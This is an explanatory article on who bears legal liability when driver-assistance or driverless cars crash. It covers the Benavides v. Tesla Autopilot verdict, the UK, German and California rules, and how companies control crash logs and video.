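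On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car crossed the junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV, which struck Naibel Benavides, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides died, and Angulo was badly injured.

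The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let Autopilot operate on roads it wasn't designed for, failed to monitor drivers closely enough and encouraged them to trust it too much. Tesla blamed only McGee, whose foot was on the accelerator, overriding Autopilot's control of the car's speed. It said no car could have prevented the crash.

The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages, which cover the victims' losses, at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

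Punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of the $243 million in damages against Tesla. A company might treat the remaining $43 million, which is compensation, as a cost of doing business, but $243 million for one crash gives it a much stronger reason to improve its driver monitoring. The large punitive share also makes the total sensitive to legal arguments that have little to do with the crash. Tesla has argued that punitive damages should not exceed three times its share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $170 million.

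In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal.

The verdict does not bind other juries. Tesla had won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023, and another jury might have cleared it again by giving more weight to the fact that McGee was pressing the accelerator. But the verdict undermines the argument that a company has done its part once it tells drivers to pay attention, because the jury held Tesla responsible for making McGee's mistake easier to make even though he was plainly at fault.

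In some Autopilot cases, prosecutors have again charged only the driver. In December 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California and killed two people in another car. Prosecutors charged the Tesla's driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022, and Newsday described the case as probably the first felony case of its kind.

### Tesla's statement to the Senate

In February 2026, Tesla told the US Senate that it would accept responsibility for errors by its software. This may still be consistent with its defence in *Benavides*, the Miami case, where it argued that the driver had caused the crash, not the software. Tesla could make the same argument about almost any crash in a supervised car.

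Who is responsible therefore depends largely on what counts as a software error. Suppose a car using FSD (Supervised) fails to brake for a pedestrian, and the owner, who is looking at the scenery, doesn't brake either. The software has made an error by any ordinary standard. But Tesla tells owners that they must supervise the car at all times, so it can argue that the system worked as described and the owner failed to supervise it.

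The promise means more for robotaxis with nobody at the wheel, because Tesla cannot blame the driver. It might still blame another road user, a remote operator or poor road markings. Volvo promised in 2015 to accept full liability for its cars when they drove themselves, but it too limited the promise to cars that the driver did not have to watch. Such a promise helps an injured pedestrian only if it is in a contract or law that she can enforce.

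### When nobody is in the driver's seat

Traffic law mostly assumes that each car has a driver. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but had nobody to ticket. Several governments have written rules for this situation, but the rules divide responsibility differently.

| Law | Who pays after a crash | Who answers for a traffic offence | Who answers for a failure to report |
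|---|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024, with an earlier insurance law | The vehicle's insurer, which can recover the money from whoever was at fault | The company behind the vehicle or its licensed operator, through regulatory penalties | The company and, in some cases, individual managers, who can face criminal charges |
| Germany's 2021 law | The vehicle's keeper and its insurer, without proof of fault | Nobody as a driver, but the keeper, manufacturer or technical supervisor can answer for breaching their own duties | The keeper, who must store certain data and supply it to the federal vehicle authority |
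| California | Whoever a civil court finds liable | The manufacturer, through a police notice | The company, which can lose its permit |
| US federal bills | State courts would still decide | States would still decide | The company, through federal penalties |

Britain's system is the most complete, although most of it is not yet in force. An injured pedestrian claims from the vehicle's insurer and doesn't have to prove how the software failed. The insurer, which has more money and expertise, can then claim against the manufacturer. A separate company, the "authorised self-driving entity", must answer to the regulator for how the car drives, and the regulator can fine it or withdraw the car's authorisation.

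The British Act also protects the person in the driver's seat while an authorised car drives itself. She is generally not guilty of an offence arising from how the car drives, unless she ignores a request to take over. The protection does not cover people who have to supervise the car. A Level 2 owner or a safety driver in Vasquez's position would still be the driver in law, so the moral crumple zone remains for them.

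Germany makes the keeper, usually the company that runs the vehicle, liable for injuries without proof of fault, up to a fixed limit. The technical supervisor does not count as the driver and is liable only for their own mistakes. This is sensible, because a supervisor who approves a manoeuvre from an office has much less information than a driver and should not be liable for every failure of the system. But if the vehicle runs a red light and hurts nobody, there may be no breach of duty by any person to punish.

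California has closed part of that gap. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must report it to the state's DMV. The notice itself carries no fine, but the DMV can restrict or suspend the permit the manufacturer needs to operate. For a company the size of Alphabet, that is a more serious threat than a traffic fine.

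Notices also suit the way software fails. A fine may deter a person who drives past a stopped school bus from doing it again, but when Waymo's cars did so repeatedly in Austin, the remedy had to cover the whole fleet because every car ran much the same software. A regulator that receives every notice can spot such a pattern sooner than separate traffic courts could, provided the police see the offences.

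Congress has spent years on bills for automated vehicles without settling who is liable. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill, would require companies to prepare safety cases and would limit states' power to regulate how automated vehicles perform. As introduced, it left compensation largely to the state courts. The Stay in Your Lane Act, which Senator Markey introduced in 2025, would require companies to define where their systems can operate safely and keep them there. That requirement addresses the plaintiffs' complaint in *Benavides* that Autopilot operated on a road it wasn't designed for.

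Leaving liability to state courts lets juries respond to new kinds of failure before legislators do, but lawsuits are slow and expensive. The Benavides family waited more than six years for a verdict, and a pedestrian with a broken wrist may not find a lawyer willing to challenge a carmaker's engineers in court.

### Who holds the logs and the video

All these rules depend on evidence, and the company usually holds most of it.

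| Record | Who usually holds it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Software log | The company | What the car detected and why it did or didn't brake |
| Cabin video | The company | Where the supervisor was looking |
| Event data recorder | The car's owner | Speed, braking and steering just before the crash |
| Remote assistance records | The company | What the car asked and what staff answered |
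| Supervision records | The company | Whether managers checked on their drivers |

Under a 2015 US law, the data in a car's event data recorder belongs to the car's owner or lessee. That data can show that the driver didn't brake, but not whether the software had detected the pedestrian or warned the driver. An owner who wants to show that the car misled her generally needs the company's logs.

Early evidence can also shape opinion before the full record is available. The day after the Tempe crash, the city's police chief told a newspaper that it would have been difficult to avoid, whether the software or a person was driving. Two days later, police released dashcam footage that made the road look much darker than it was. By June, after examining the streaming records and the cabin video, the department had concluded that the crash was "entirely avoidable".

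That second conclusion was better supported, but the evidence about Vasquez was still more direct than the evidence about Uber's managers. A camera had recorded her face throughout the drive. There was no comparable record of the managers deciding not to review the video, so NTSB had to reconstruct their decisions from interviews and documents.

Federal law bars the use of the NTSB's accident reports in civil claims for damages, although courts can admit its investigators' factual reports. The rule encourages companies to cooperate with safety investigators, since the agency's conclusions can't be read out to a jury. But a family seeking compensation may have to pay its own experts to establish much of what the government has already found.

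Tesla told the plaintiffs in the Benavides case for years that it could not find the car's record of the crash. Minutes after the crash, the car had sent the record to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. An expert the plaintiffs hired recovered the record from the car's computer, and it showed what the software had detected before the impact. Tesla called its failure to produce the record a mistake and denied hiding it. The plaintiffs could contradict Tesla only because the car's computer had survived and they could afford to have someone examine it.

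Redaction causes a similar problem for the public. The three fields that companies can ask NHTSA to withhold contain most of what someone would need to assign responsibility. The software version would show whether a known fault had been fixed. The operating-domain field would show whether the car was somewhere it should not have been, as the plaintiffs alleged in *Benavides*. The narrative might show whether the supervisor tried to intervene. Without these fields, a reader learns that a car hit someone but cannot tell whether to blame the software, the supervisor or the company that put them on that road.

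Companies have legitimate reasons for some secrecy, because narratives can reveal how their software works and cabin video shows identifiable people. A regulator could protect trade secrets and privacy by keeping the raw files confidential and publishing a standard set of answers, such as whether the software detected the pedestrian, how long before impact, and whether the supervisor was looking at the road. But a company may still mislead the regulator, as Cruise did, so someone independent has to be able to check the answers against the logs.

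German law requires companies to record more than US rules do. An autonomous vehicle there must store data when it crashes, when it narrowly avoids a crash, and when its technical supervisor intervenes. People with a legal claim from a crash can ask the keeper for the data they need to pursue it. If the United States required the same of cars with safety drivers, investigators could count the errors those drivers caught as well as the ones they missed.
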